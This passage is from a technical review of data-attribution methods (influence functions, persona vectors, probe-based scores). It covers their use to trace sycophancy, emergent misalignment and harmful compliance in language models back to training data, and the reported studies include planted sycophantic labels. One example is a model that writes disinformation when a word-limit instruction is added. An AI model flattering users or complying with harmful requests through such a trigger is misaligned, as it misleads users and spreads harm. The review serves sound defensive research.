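Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, connect the two stages. They treat fine-tuning as if it included a penalty, $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}\|^2$, for moving away from the pre-trained parameters $\theta^{\text{pt}}$. A change in the pre-training data then shifts the starting point, which in turn shifts the fine-tuned model. The influence of a pre-training example $z$ on the fine-tuned model is

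$$-\alpha\,\nabla f^\top\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta^{\text{pt}})$$

where $H_{\text{pt}}$ and $H_{\text{ft}}$ are the Hessians of the two stages. Bao and colleagues leave out the constant $-\alpha$, which affects only the scale and the sign convention.

In a direction where $H_{\text{ft}}$ has curvature $h$, a fraction $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$ of the original shift remains. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, 4% of the shift remains where $h$ is 0.24, and all of it remains where the fine-tuning loss is flat ($h = 0$). Pre-training should therefore matter most for behaviors that fine-tuning hardly affects.

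This method did better than the single-stage formula that Grosse and colleagues used on a test of tracing facts to their sources. But it adds a penalty that the real fine-tuning may not have included, and the user has to choose $\alpha$. The derivation also assumes a fixed fine-tuning dataset. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the responses it trains on, so changing the pre-trained model would also change the fine-tuning data.

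### A different counterfactual

The derivation of the basic formula assumes that training ends at a unique best set of parameters. Large networks have many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how much this matters on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained one to classify iris flowers, then compared the predicted effects of removing examples with the actual effects, measured by retraining without those examples.

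The rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 when it did not. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth also lowered it. The Hessian was exact, so a better approximation of it could not have fixed these failures.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. They divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts, of which three were much the largest:

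- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula describes small movements around the finished ones.
- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters.
- If training stopped early, retraining includes further progress that has nothing to do with the removed example.

The other two parts, the straight-line approximation and the error in the inverse-Hessian product, were small. Bae and colleagues therefore defined the question that the formula does answer, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). For a small weight $\epsilon$ on example $z$, it is the set of parameters that minimizes

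$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

where $\theta^s$ are the finished parameters and $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the model's output on training example $i$ has moved. In other words, we adjust the finished model to fit $z$ slightly better or worse while disturbing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

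This was tested on five networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, with 20 randomly chosen training examples removed one at a time. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the actual change in test loss under each kind of retraining.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
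| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removals per network, the results in the first two columns are noisy, but they contain no evidence that the estimates predict retraining. The estimates match the PBRF much more closely, though the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

A high score for a preference pair is therefore evidence that the finished model would agree less if we adjusted it to fit that pair less well. It doesn't establish that the model would have been less sycophantic if raters had never labelled the pair. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, adopts this narrower reading and does not treat its scores as direct predictions of retraining. Grosse and colleagues also checked EK-FAC against the PBRF, and they expect influence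 functions to miss large reorganizations inside a network during training. If a habit of agreeing arose from such a reorganization, scores computed at the end of training could miss the examples that triggered it.

Retraining is also not a completely fixed standard, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and proposes predicting how a change in the data shifts the whole distribution of results. It also shows, without assuming a bowl-shaped loss, that influence functions are a limit of a method that follows an example's effect through every training step. This result answers part of the theoretical objection but does not address the poor correlations in the table.

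*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) explains that influence scores computed for two different versions of a model are not comparable, because they describe different local problems. A developer who cleans the data and retrains therefore can't show success with lower influence scores in the new model, and has to measure the behaviour itself.

### Scoring estimates against retraining

Removing one example from a large dataset often changes the trained model less than random variation between training runs does, so researchers commonly test many influence scores together. One such test is the *linear datamodelling score* (LDS). Researchers train models on random subsets of the data, record each model's loss on a test example, and predict that loss by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the model's subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses,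 averaged over test examples.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 such subsets, each with half of the training text, for the small language model GPT-2. In a second test, it ranks blocks of text by influence and retrains the model to check the ranking. The second test is closer to what a developer wants to know, since a method can rank large random subsets well and still misrank the few most influential examples.

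Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, used the LDS to evaluate an alternative that needs no Hessian. Their *local Bayesian influence function* adds random noise to the finished parameters many times, while a pull towards the original values and towards low training loss keeps them close. The influence of $z$ on $f$ is then

$$-\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\, f(\theta)\big)$$

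over the sampled parameters. If the loss on a training example and the loss on a test example tend to rise and fall together, training on the first should help with the second. In the one-weight model, $w$ would vary around its best value with a variance of about $1/(10\times0.24)$, or 0.417. Multiplying by the pro-agreement gradient of −0.4 and changing the sign gives 0.167, the same size as before. With larger variations, the covariance also reflects bends in the loss that the ordinary formula ignores.

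On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the Bayesian scores predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC, and both did better than plain dot products of gradients. On a language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian scores did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling from language models. For the largest models they timed, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster on a small set of examples, but checking those scores by retraining would have taken too much compute. In slides for the ICLR conference, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) list a model size of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of data among the method's limits.

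### Can the scores find a known cause?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the method on fine-tuned chat models where they knew which data had caused a behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 0.24% to about 91%, and mixing in ordinary examples barely lowered that figure. For each harmful response, they checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was one of the 20.

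When half of the data were harmful, DataInf succeeded 92.5% of the time. When only 8% were harmful, it succeeded 7.3% of the time with Llama 2 and 10% with Mistral, about as often as picking an example at random. Choosing the example whose internal activations were most similar to those of the test case succeeded at least 96% of the time with both models. On arithmetic problems, the influence methods found an example of the right type at least 94% of the time.

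The first of Li and colleagues' three explanations is that the damping term is so much larger than the Hessian that the scores reduce to dot products of gradients. This fits their finding that methods with and without a Hessian gave similar results. It can't be true in general, though, because Grosse and colleagues found that EK-FAC, which Li and colleagues did not try, matched the PBRF better than dot products did in every test, including one on a language model.

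Their second explanation is that fine-tuning may not settle at a stable point, which makes the gradients unreliable. The third is that parameter changes do not correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made the model comply. However, the factor $\nabla f$ in the formula also accounts for direction, so two movements of equal length can have very different predicted effects.

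The test may also require something that a correct leave-one-out score would not provide. If 20 examples all teach compliance, deleting one may change almost nothing, because the other 19 remain. The true individual effects would then all be close to zero, and small errors would determine the ranking. This may be why DataInf traced instructions for insider trading to an answer about recycling paper. Preference data can have the same redundancy on a much larger scale, with thousands of labels that each reward agreement slightly.

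## Influence functions applied to preference labels

A reward model that has learned to favour agreement will do badly on pairs where the less sycophantic response was preferred. To look for the labels responsible, Min and colleagues collect a small validation set of such pairs and use the reward model's loss on it as the quantity $f$ in the influence formula. A training pair with a positive score is predicted to raise this loss, which makes its label suspect.

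The earlier reward model with one weight was trained on six pairs that favour agreement and four that favour correction. If the validation set is a single pair in which a correction won, the gradient of its loss is 0.6, so each pro-agreement pair scores $0.6 \times 0.4 / 0.24 = 1$ and each pro-correction pair scores −1.5. Removing one pro-agreement pair should lower the validation loss by 0.1, and retraining without that pair lowers it by 0.105.

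All six pro-agreement pairs get the same positive score, even if the user was right in some of them. A real reward model has more than one weight and might separate those cases, but only if the validation pairs also distinguish them.

### Planting sycophantic labels

Testing a detector requires knowing which labels are biased. Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from the "online" helpfulness data in HH-RLHF, where they expected more sycophancy because the responses came from models with more preference training. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each response for sycophancy from 1 to 5, and Min and colleagues averaged the two ratings. They swapped the label when the chosen response was less sycophantic than the rejected one by less than 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of the labels, or about 625.

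A reward model based on Llama 3 8B was trained on the altered data. The validation set held 171 unaltered pairs in which, by the same ratings, people had chosen the less sycophantic response. A parallel experiment swapped 6.56% of labels to favour longer responses.

The researchers report the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly picked planted pair has a higher influence score than a randomly picked unaltered one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Influence scores reached 0.711 for sycophancy and 0.800 for length. The best of four simpler scores for sycophancy, the reward model's lack of confidence in the label, reached 0.585.

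GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro also served as detectors. At the same rate of false alarms, the influence method's detection rate for sycophancy was 14.8% above GPT-4o's and 11.9% above Gemini's. But these models were prompted to choose the more helpful and honest response, and only three worked examples hinted at sycophancy. Their own sycophancy ratings had defined the planted errors, so flagging every pair whose chosen response had the higher rating would have caught all 625, along with about 14% of the other pairs, judging by the validation data. The experiment therefore can't show that influence functions find sycophancy better than a language model prompted to detect it directly.

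A different test ranked the methods in the opposite order. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and removed the 6,000 that each method ranked worst. A language model reading the examples caught 97.3% of the bad advice, while influence scores computed with EK-FAC caught 70.8%.

### How many flagged labels are false alarms?

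The AUC doesn't depend on how rare the biased labels are, but the amount of checking needed to find them does. Min and colleagues report two further measures in their appendix. *Average precision* is the share of flagged pairs that were planted, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. The other measure is the share of unaltered pairs that are not flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 80% of the planted ones, which is 48.9% for sycophancy and 66.4% for length. The last three rows of the table follow from those rates.

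| | Sycophancy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Planted labels | 625 | 984 |
| AUC | 0.711 | 0.800 |
| Average precision | 12.1% | 23.7% |
| Planted labels caught at the 80% threshold | 500 | 787 |
| Unaltered labels flagged with them | 7,350 | 4,710 |
| Share of flagged labels that were planted | 6% | 14% |

To find 500 of the 625 sycophantic labels, someone would have to read more than half the dataset. Only about one in sixteen flagged pairs (6%) would have a sycophantic label, barely better than the 4.2% found by reading pairs at random. A stricter threshold raises this share, since the average precision is nearly three times the base rate, but it misses more of the planted labels.

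Some of these false alarms may be correct detections, because HH-RLHF had biased labels before anyone altered it and the count treats flagging them as an error. Only one of the four pairs with the highest sycophancy scores was planted, yet Min and colleagues judged that the chosen response in all four leaned towards the user. In one, the user thanks the assistant for analysing a story. The rejected response is "You're welcome!", while the chosen one offers sympathy for the user's unhappy romantic experience and suggests counselling.

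### Labels that raters really gave

To look for natural bias, the researchers trained reward models on the original labels and took the 100 pairs with the highest influence scores, plus 100 random pairs for comparison. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the study, chose the more helpful and honest response without seeing the original label.

The paper's main text gives the survey results for length, where the annotators disagreed with 47 of the 100 flagged labels and 13 of the 100 random ones. The appendix gives the results for sycophancy, where they disagreed with 55 flagged labels and 33 random ones. The sycophancy difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the annotators disputed flagged labels only 1.7 times as often as random ones, compared with 3.6 times for length.

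The annotators judged helpfulness, so a disputed label isn't necessarily a sycophantic one. A third of random labels were disputed, so many of the 55 could be ordinary mistakes. The influence formula would give such mistakes high scores anyway, because a label has a large gradient when the reward model assigns it a low probability. Asking the annotators which response was more sycophantic would have been a better test of whether the scores identify sycophantic labels.

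Min and colleagues print three of the flagged pairs, and the user does not assert a clear falsehood in any of them. One user says it is still a good sentiment to say "God bless", and the chosen response begins, "Absolutely. I personally agree." Another has looked up the assistant's answer about two banks and thinks it is correct, and the chosen response thanks them warmly for the research. These are cases of effusiveness or flattery, so they offer little evidence that the method finds labels that reward giving up a correct answer.

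On 100 responses, the two language models' sycophancy ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with the combined ratings of two researchers, whose own ratings had a correlation of only 0.62 with each other. The planted errors and validation pairs both depend on the models' ratings, so a detector could do well by finding whatever the models rate as sycophantic.

### The validation set defines the bias

The influence formula contains no definition of sycophancy, so its only information about the trait comes from the validation pairs. When Min and colleagues looked for planted length bias, using validation pairs in which the *longer* response had won lowered the AUC from 0.800 to 0.202. Reversing this second ranking would give an AUC of 0.798, almost the same as the first. For sycophancy, too, pairs in which the more sycophantic response had won made a worse validation set.

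The source of the pairs also matters. The AUC for length was 0.620 with 145 validation pairs in which the shorter response had won, taken from another dataset, HelpSteer2. Its prompts are more varied, and its responses come from a newer model. The number of pairs matters less, because detection stopped improving at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy.

Validation sets are harder to design for sycophancy than for length, because a training pair that rightly rewards agreement can look harmful if every validation pair rewards the less agreeable response. A better set would include pairs in which the user is wrong and the preferred response corrects them, and others in which the user is right and the preferred response agrees. A general preference for agreement would then help on some validation pairs and hurt on others, so the scores should depend more on whether a label rewards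 agreement with a *mistake*. Trying several validation sets adds little computing time. For 100,000 pairs, compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, but computing the scores from them took 92 seconds.

### Does correcting the flagged labels help?

Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the highest scores and retrained the reward model. The table shows how often the retrained model gave a higher reward to the response people had chosen, on the 171 validation pairs and on 150 other pairs in which people had chosen the more sycophantic response.

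| Training labels | Less sycophantic response won | More sycophantic response won |
|---|---|---|
| With planted errors | 55.6% | 74.0% |
| Top 2.09% reversed | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| Top 4.17% reversed | 62.0% | 69.3% |
| Top 6.26% reversed | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Original human labels | 62.6% | 74.0% |

At the highest dose, the model did better on the first set than one trained on the original labels. The researchers suggest that the reversals also removed bias that was already in HH-RLHF. This is plausible, because the average precision is too low for most of the 939 reversed labels to have been planted errors. Across both sets, the model was right on 70% of pairs, compared with 68% for the model trained on the original labels and 64% for the one trained with the planted errors.

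The large gain in the first column is less impressive because the researchers reversed the labels that the formula predicted were raising the loss on those same 171 pairs. They did not test the retrained model on new pairs of that kind or run a control that reversed an equal number of random labels. The losses in the second column suggest that part of the change was a general shift away from agreement. The researchers also did not train an assistant against the corrected reward model, so the effect on what users would see is unknown.

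In a second experiment, Min and colleagues tried to correct the rater instead of the labels. A simulated non-expert labelled 8,218 pairs by a weighted sum of four qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, and a simulated expert labelled 432 pairs using different weights. Min and colleagues used influence scores to split the non-expert's pairs into helpful and harmful halves, then fitted a classifier to find which qualities distinguished the two. When they replaced the non-expert's weights with the classifier's, agreement with the expert rose by 15.8% from about 73%. In principle, the same procedure could show that a group of raters gives too much weight to agreeing with the user. The simulation was an easier case because both raters had identical scores for each quality and differed only in how they weighted them.

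Deleting suspect pairs has had a smaller effect than reversing them. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a reward model with about a billion parameters on roughly 8,500 pairs of short summaries. To save computation, they left out the original posts, so the model could score summaries on style and plausibility but not accuracy. Their validation set was 100 random pairs, so they were looking for generally harmful labels rather than a particular bias.

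Removing the worst 10% of pairs and retraining raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on all the data. The gain was not statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs, although removing pairs by influence score did better than removing 10% at random. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also tried *gradient similarity*, which uses dot products of gradients without the Hessian. It was about as good as random choice at finding harmful pairs but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% it ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%. They speculate that harmful labels contradict the consensus of the data where the loss curves steeply, so finding them requires the Hessian.

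In the one-weight model, deleting a pro-agreement pair lowers the weight from 0.405 to 0.223. Reversing its label instead leaves five pairs on each side, and the weight falls to zero. Reversal has a larger effect because it removes a pair that favors agreement and adds one against it.

### From the reward model to the assistant

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, extend the method to the stages that produce the assistant itself. They trained four models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, using SFT on about 100,000 examples from HH-RLHF. They then trained each resulting model separately with DPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. They adapted the DataInf approximation to each stage by using the imitation loss for SFT, the DPO loss for DPO, and the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss for PPO. Their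 test pairs contrast a model's responses before and after each stage, instead of using trusted human choices.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju measured toxicity, stereotypical bias, ethics, truthfulness and privacy, but not sycophancy. The closest measure is the bias test, which asks the model whether it agrees with each of 1,152 stereotyped statements. Agreement rose from below 40% to above 80%, mostly during SFT. They suggest this was sycophancy, because the helpfulness data made the models more willing to agree with users. But a model that had learned to answer yes regardless of the question, or had absorbed the stereotypes, would score the same. Asking about harmless false statements, sometimes presented as the user's own opinion and sometimes not, would help to separate these explanations.

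The researchers averaged the influence scores into a contribution score for each stage and behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the two largest models, the results lay between about −0.02 and 0.12. Each set of scores was divided by its own largest value, so the scores can't be compared in size across stages and don't settle which stage mattered most. The evidence that SFT mattered most for bias comes instead from testing the models after each stage. For PPO, the attribution covers the reward model but not what the policy learned from it.

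Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju justify the approximation by arguing that all three losses are convex. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between two rewards, but the derivation needs it to be convex in the network's parameters, which doesn't follow. They also picked example pairs that looked harmful to them and found that the scores mostly matched their intuition. They did not remove high-scoring data and retrain.

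### Reweighting and rewriting

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* does include retraining, but it studies a different behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers ranked 64,000 SFT examples by influence. They selected the 1,600 examples predicted to encourage declining most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most, changed one group at a time, and retrained from the start.

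Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, often no better than doing the same to random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Varying the weight did not produce a steady trend either. Rosser and Lee had similar trouble when filtering Olmo 3's SFT data, as did Blank and colleagues when using another attribution method to filter its preference pairs for sycophancy.

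Replacing the responses worked much better. When the researchers kept each prompt but substituted a stock refusal to answer, the 7-billion-parameter model declined more of the unanswerable questions:

| Examples rewritten | Share of unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Random | 50.2% |
| Predicted to encourage declining | 59.7% |
| Predicted to discourage declining | 63.3% |

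Replacing the responses with stock statements of compliance, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request", had the opposite effect. Although rewriting led to the improvement shown in the table, the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to between 68% and 71%. In a further test on harmful requests, rewriting also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Examples at both ends of the ranking were good targets for rewriting, although the formula predicts opposite effects for them. The scores apparently identified prompts where a new response would have a large effect, but did not reliably predict the effect of the original responses. The researchers acknowledge that rewriting a response is different from making the small change in weight that an influence score describes. Successfully steering the model this way is therefore weak evidence that the original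 examples caused its behaviour.

The study didn't test sycophancy or preference pairs, but researchers could test its method on sycophancy by using influence scores to find prompts in which users state a mistaken belief, then writing corrections for the assistant to imitate. Writing these corrections would take more care than inserting stock refusals, because the right response depends on the mistake.

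Reweighting preference pairs can still change a reward model substantially. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) adjusted the weight of every pair in a training set instead of deleting a few. They targeted the reward model's tendency to favour long and heavily formatted responses. For each pair, they estimated its *susceptibility* for each part of a benchmark, which is the Bayesian influence function computed with the pair's loss minus the average training loss. They put these values in a matrix, with a row for each part of the benchmark and a column for each pair, and solved for the changes in weight that should produce a chosen change in the benchmark losses.

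After retraining, a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy rose by 14.2 points, to 56.6%, on the part of the benchmark where the better answer has the plainer style. It fell by 14.0 points where the better answer is longer or more formatted, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Wang and colleagues had set out to produce both changes. The same approach to sycophancy could produce a reward model that more often favors answers correcting mistaken users, but less often favors answers agreeing with users who are right.

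## Attribution methods that use the model's internal representations

An influence function requires a proxy for the behaviour being studied, such as the 171 validation pairs that Min and colleagues used for sycophancy. A direction in the model's activations can also serve as this proxy. Researchers first find a vector that tracks a trait, then rank training examples by how far each one moves the model's activations in that direction.

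The ranking is correlational, because it measures a resemblance between activations. Only a retraining test can show whether the highest-ranked examples cause the behaviour.

### Projecting responses onto a persona vector

A *persona vector* is a direction for a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues showed that such vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will push a model towards the trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for their score, the *projection difference*:

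$$s(x,y) = v^\top\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

Here $v$ is the persona vector, $y$ is the training response to prompt $x$, and $y'$ is the model's own response before fine-tuning. The activations at one layer are $a(x,y)$ for the training response and $a(x,y')$ for the model's own. Another score, the *Vector Filter*, takes less compute because it omits the $a(x,y')$ term, so the model doesn't have to generate a response to every prompt.

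The Vector Filter and the projection difference can rank examples differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gushing review of a poem projects to 5 and the model's own review to 4.8, while a mildly flattering answer about tax projects to 2 and the model's own answer to 0.5. The Vector Filter ranks the poem review first (5 against 2), but the projection difference ranks the tax answer first (1.5 against 0.2) because the model already gushes about poems and would learn little from another gushing review.

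Both scores use only the model as it was before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen a dataset without training on it.

### Influence on a direction

Kowal and colleagues' own method, *Concept Influence*, keeps the machinery of influence functions but changes what they explain. An ordinary influence function usually starts from the loss on a test response, so a training example can score highly just because it shares words with that response. Concept Influence starts from the projection $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x)$ instead. With the sign convention used earlier, the influence of a training example $z$ is

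$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\nabla f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

A positive score predicts that giving $z$ more weight would increase the projection onto $v$ when the model reads the test text.

In one of the paper's examples, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. The ordinary influence function ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and food as the most influential, while Concept Influence ranked groups about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression highest.

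Concept Influence still depends somewhat on the wording of the test text, because the gradient of $f_v$ is computed on that text. As test text, Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's responses that a language-model judge had graded highest for the trait. Averaging over five such responses gave much the same results as using one.

They also derive the projection scores from Concept Influence. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the parameters, and let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to those activations. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f_v$ is $J_{\text{test}}^\top v$ and the gradient of the training loss is $J_{\text{train}}^\top g$. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix gives

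$$-\,v^\top J_{\text{test}} J_{\text{train}}^\top\, g$$

Replacing the product of the two $J$ matrices with the identity leaves $-v^\top g$. The vector $-g$ points towards activations that would make the training response more likely. If we replace $-g$ with the difference between the activations for the training response and those for the model's own response, we get the projection difference.

Kowal and colleagues call the projection scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but they give no bound on the error from any of these replacements. The first replacement discards the curvature of the loss. The derivation is a reason to expect the rankings to be related, and the researchers test experimentally how useful each ranking is.

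### Removing the top-ranked examples

Those experiments used four fine-tuning datasets, in which half of the responses were ordinary and half were harmful or wrong: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty arithmetic. Training on such narrow material can change how a model behaves on unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Kowal and colleagues ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model, and had a judge grade it for evil or sycophancy. They also removed the lowest-scoring examples to see whether the trait would grow stronger.

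For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, projection difference and Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Projection difference did best on the opinions and medical data. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the model was already somewhat sycophantic, at about 5%, so subtracting its own response helped isolate the examples that would make it more sycophantic. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vector-based methods again beat ordinary influence functions, and the simple Vector Filter worked well, especially on the same two datasets.

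For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence was the best method on all four datasets. Training on a small set of top-ranked examples could also raise the evil score more than training on the full dataset. With the insecure-code data, the score was about 10% after training on a selected subset, compared with about 1% after training on all of it. The projection scores were less reliable when the training data looked nothing like the test questions. On the faulty arithmetic data, the Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples.

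These retraining tests are fairly easy because half of each dataset was bad by design. Concept Influence and the ordinary influence functions also started from test responses taken from the same evaluation that graded the retrained models, so both methods had information about the test in advance.

The projection scores are much faster to compute. The table gives the time to score 1,000 examples, excluding the time to approximate the inverse Hessian for the last two methods.

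| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |

At these rates, 260,000 examples would take about 4 hours with the Vector Filter and 3.5 days with Concept Influence. In a summary of the work, Kowal and colleagues recommend the gradient-based methods when the training data and the test questions differ greatly, and the projection scores when they are similar.

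The methods were also tested on real conversations, though only for the evil trait. The data came from OASST1, a public collection of human-written, assistant-style conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on the English part raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of the data that the Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same conversation score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. This test doesn't show whether the filter would work as well for sycophancy, which is harder to spot in ordinary conversation than toxicity.

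### Matching preference pairs to a change in behaviour

DPO trains on the contrast between two responses, so a score for preference pairs should reflect that contrast. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri built such a score in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. They wanted to explain a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI. After SFT, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but usually complied if the user added a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

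Xiao and Aranguri first looked for prompts on which the two versions of the model behaved differently. Out of 8,000 harmful requests written by another model, they kept the 150 on which only the DPO version complied, and only when the formatting instruction was present. They then averaged the difference between the two versions' responses:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}} = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\Big[\bar a\big(p_i, r_i^{\text{DPO}}\big) - \bar a\big(p_i, r_i^{\text{SFT}}\big)\Big]$$

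Here $\bar a(p,r)$ is the average activation at layer 20 while the SFT model reads response $r$ to prompt $p$. The SFT model reads both responses, including the one that the DPO model wrote. For each training pair $d$, with chosen response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$, they computed

$$v_d = \bar a\big(p_d, r_d^+\big) - \bar a\big(p_d, r_d^-\big)$$

and ranked the pairs by the cosine of the angle between $v_d$ and $v_{\text{behaviour}}$. A high cosine means that the chosen response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the new behaviour differs from the old.

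The cosine ignores the size of the difference. If the behaviour vector is (1, 0), a pair with the difference (0.1, 0) scores 1, while a pair with the difference (2, 1) scores 0.89, although its component along the behaviour vector is twenty times as large.

In this case the ranking was easy to interpret. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response was the refusal.

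Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the 378,000 in the dataset, and repeated DPO from the SFT model. On 120 separate prompts taken from real conversations, the rate of harmful responses fell by 63%. The rate fell less when they removed the same number of pairs chosen at random, by a gradient-based influence method, or by a language model's toxicity ratings. The last two methods did better when only a few pairs were removed. Swapping the labels of the top 30,000 pairs lowered the harmful rate by 78% but slightly reduced the model's score on a mathematics test. Both removing the pairs and swapping their labels made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests.

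Twenty language models wrote the responses in this dataset. Removing every pair with a response from the four models that seemed most suspicious cut the harmful rate by 84%. That intervention was much less targeted, because it would remove 37% of the pairs if all twenty models appeared equally often.

Once the behaviour vector existed, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the language model's ratings.

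Researchers can also use the same approach to search for behaviours nobody has named in advance. Xiao and Aranguri computed a separate behaviour vector for each of a random set of test prompts, compared these vectors with a random set of training pairs, and looked for clusters. One cluster contained both harmful requests that the DPO model had started to answer and training pairs in which the chosen response refused. The model had learned the opposite of what those pairs were meant to teach, so a link between a behaviour and some training data doesn't always mean that the data encouraged the behaviour.

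None of these results concerns sycophancy. Blank and colleagues tried a variant of the method on sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3, but removing up to 60,000 pairs did not help.

### From planted data to ordinary data

Rosser and Lee also used each method to remove half of their mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations, then retrained a model on the rest. Besides EK-FAC and the language-model judge, they tried two methods that use activations. The first trains a probe to separate synthetic responses that strongly show a behaviour from ones that show its opposite, then scores each training example by projecting its average activation onto the probe's direction. The second, *activation shift*, adapts Xiao and Aranguri's idea to SFT by comparing how fine-tuning changes the activations on a training example with how it changes them on test prompts.

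| Method of removal | Risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The activation shift removed slightly less of the bad advice than EK-FAC did, but the retrained model showed only half as much misalignment. The activation shift may have removed examples that were more harmful, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. Either way, the share of bad examples a method removes is an imperfect predictor of misalignment after retraining.

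The same methods did much worse on ordinary data. Rosser and Lee studied a model trained on 25,000 of Olmo 3's SFT examples. One behaviour they tried to filter out was telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, which is close to social sycophancy. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples that the methods ranked highest did not reduce this behaviour significantly more than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained the word "valid" together with words such as "feelings", so the top 10% could easily have included all of these obvious candidates. Of the seven behaviours they tried to filter out, only refusal clearly responded.

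### When the direction tracks something else

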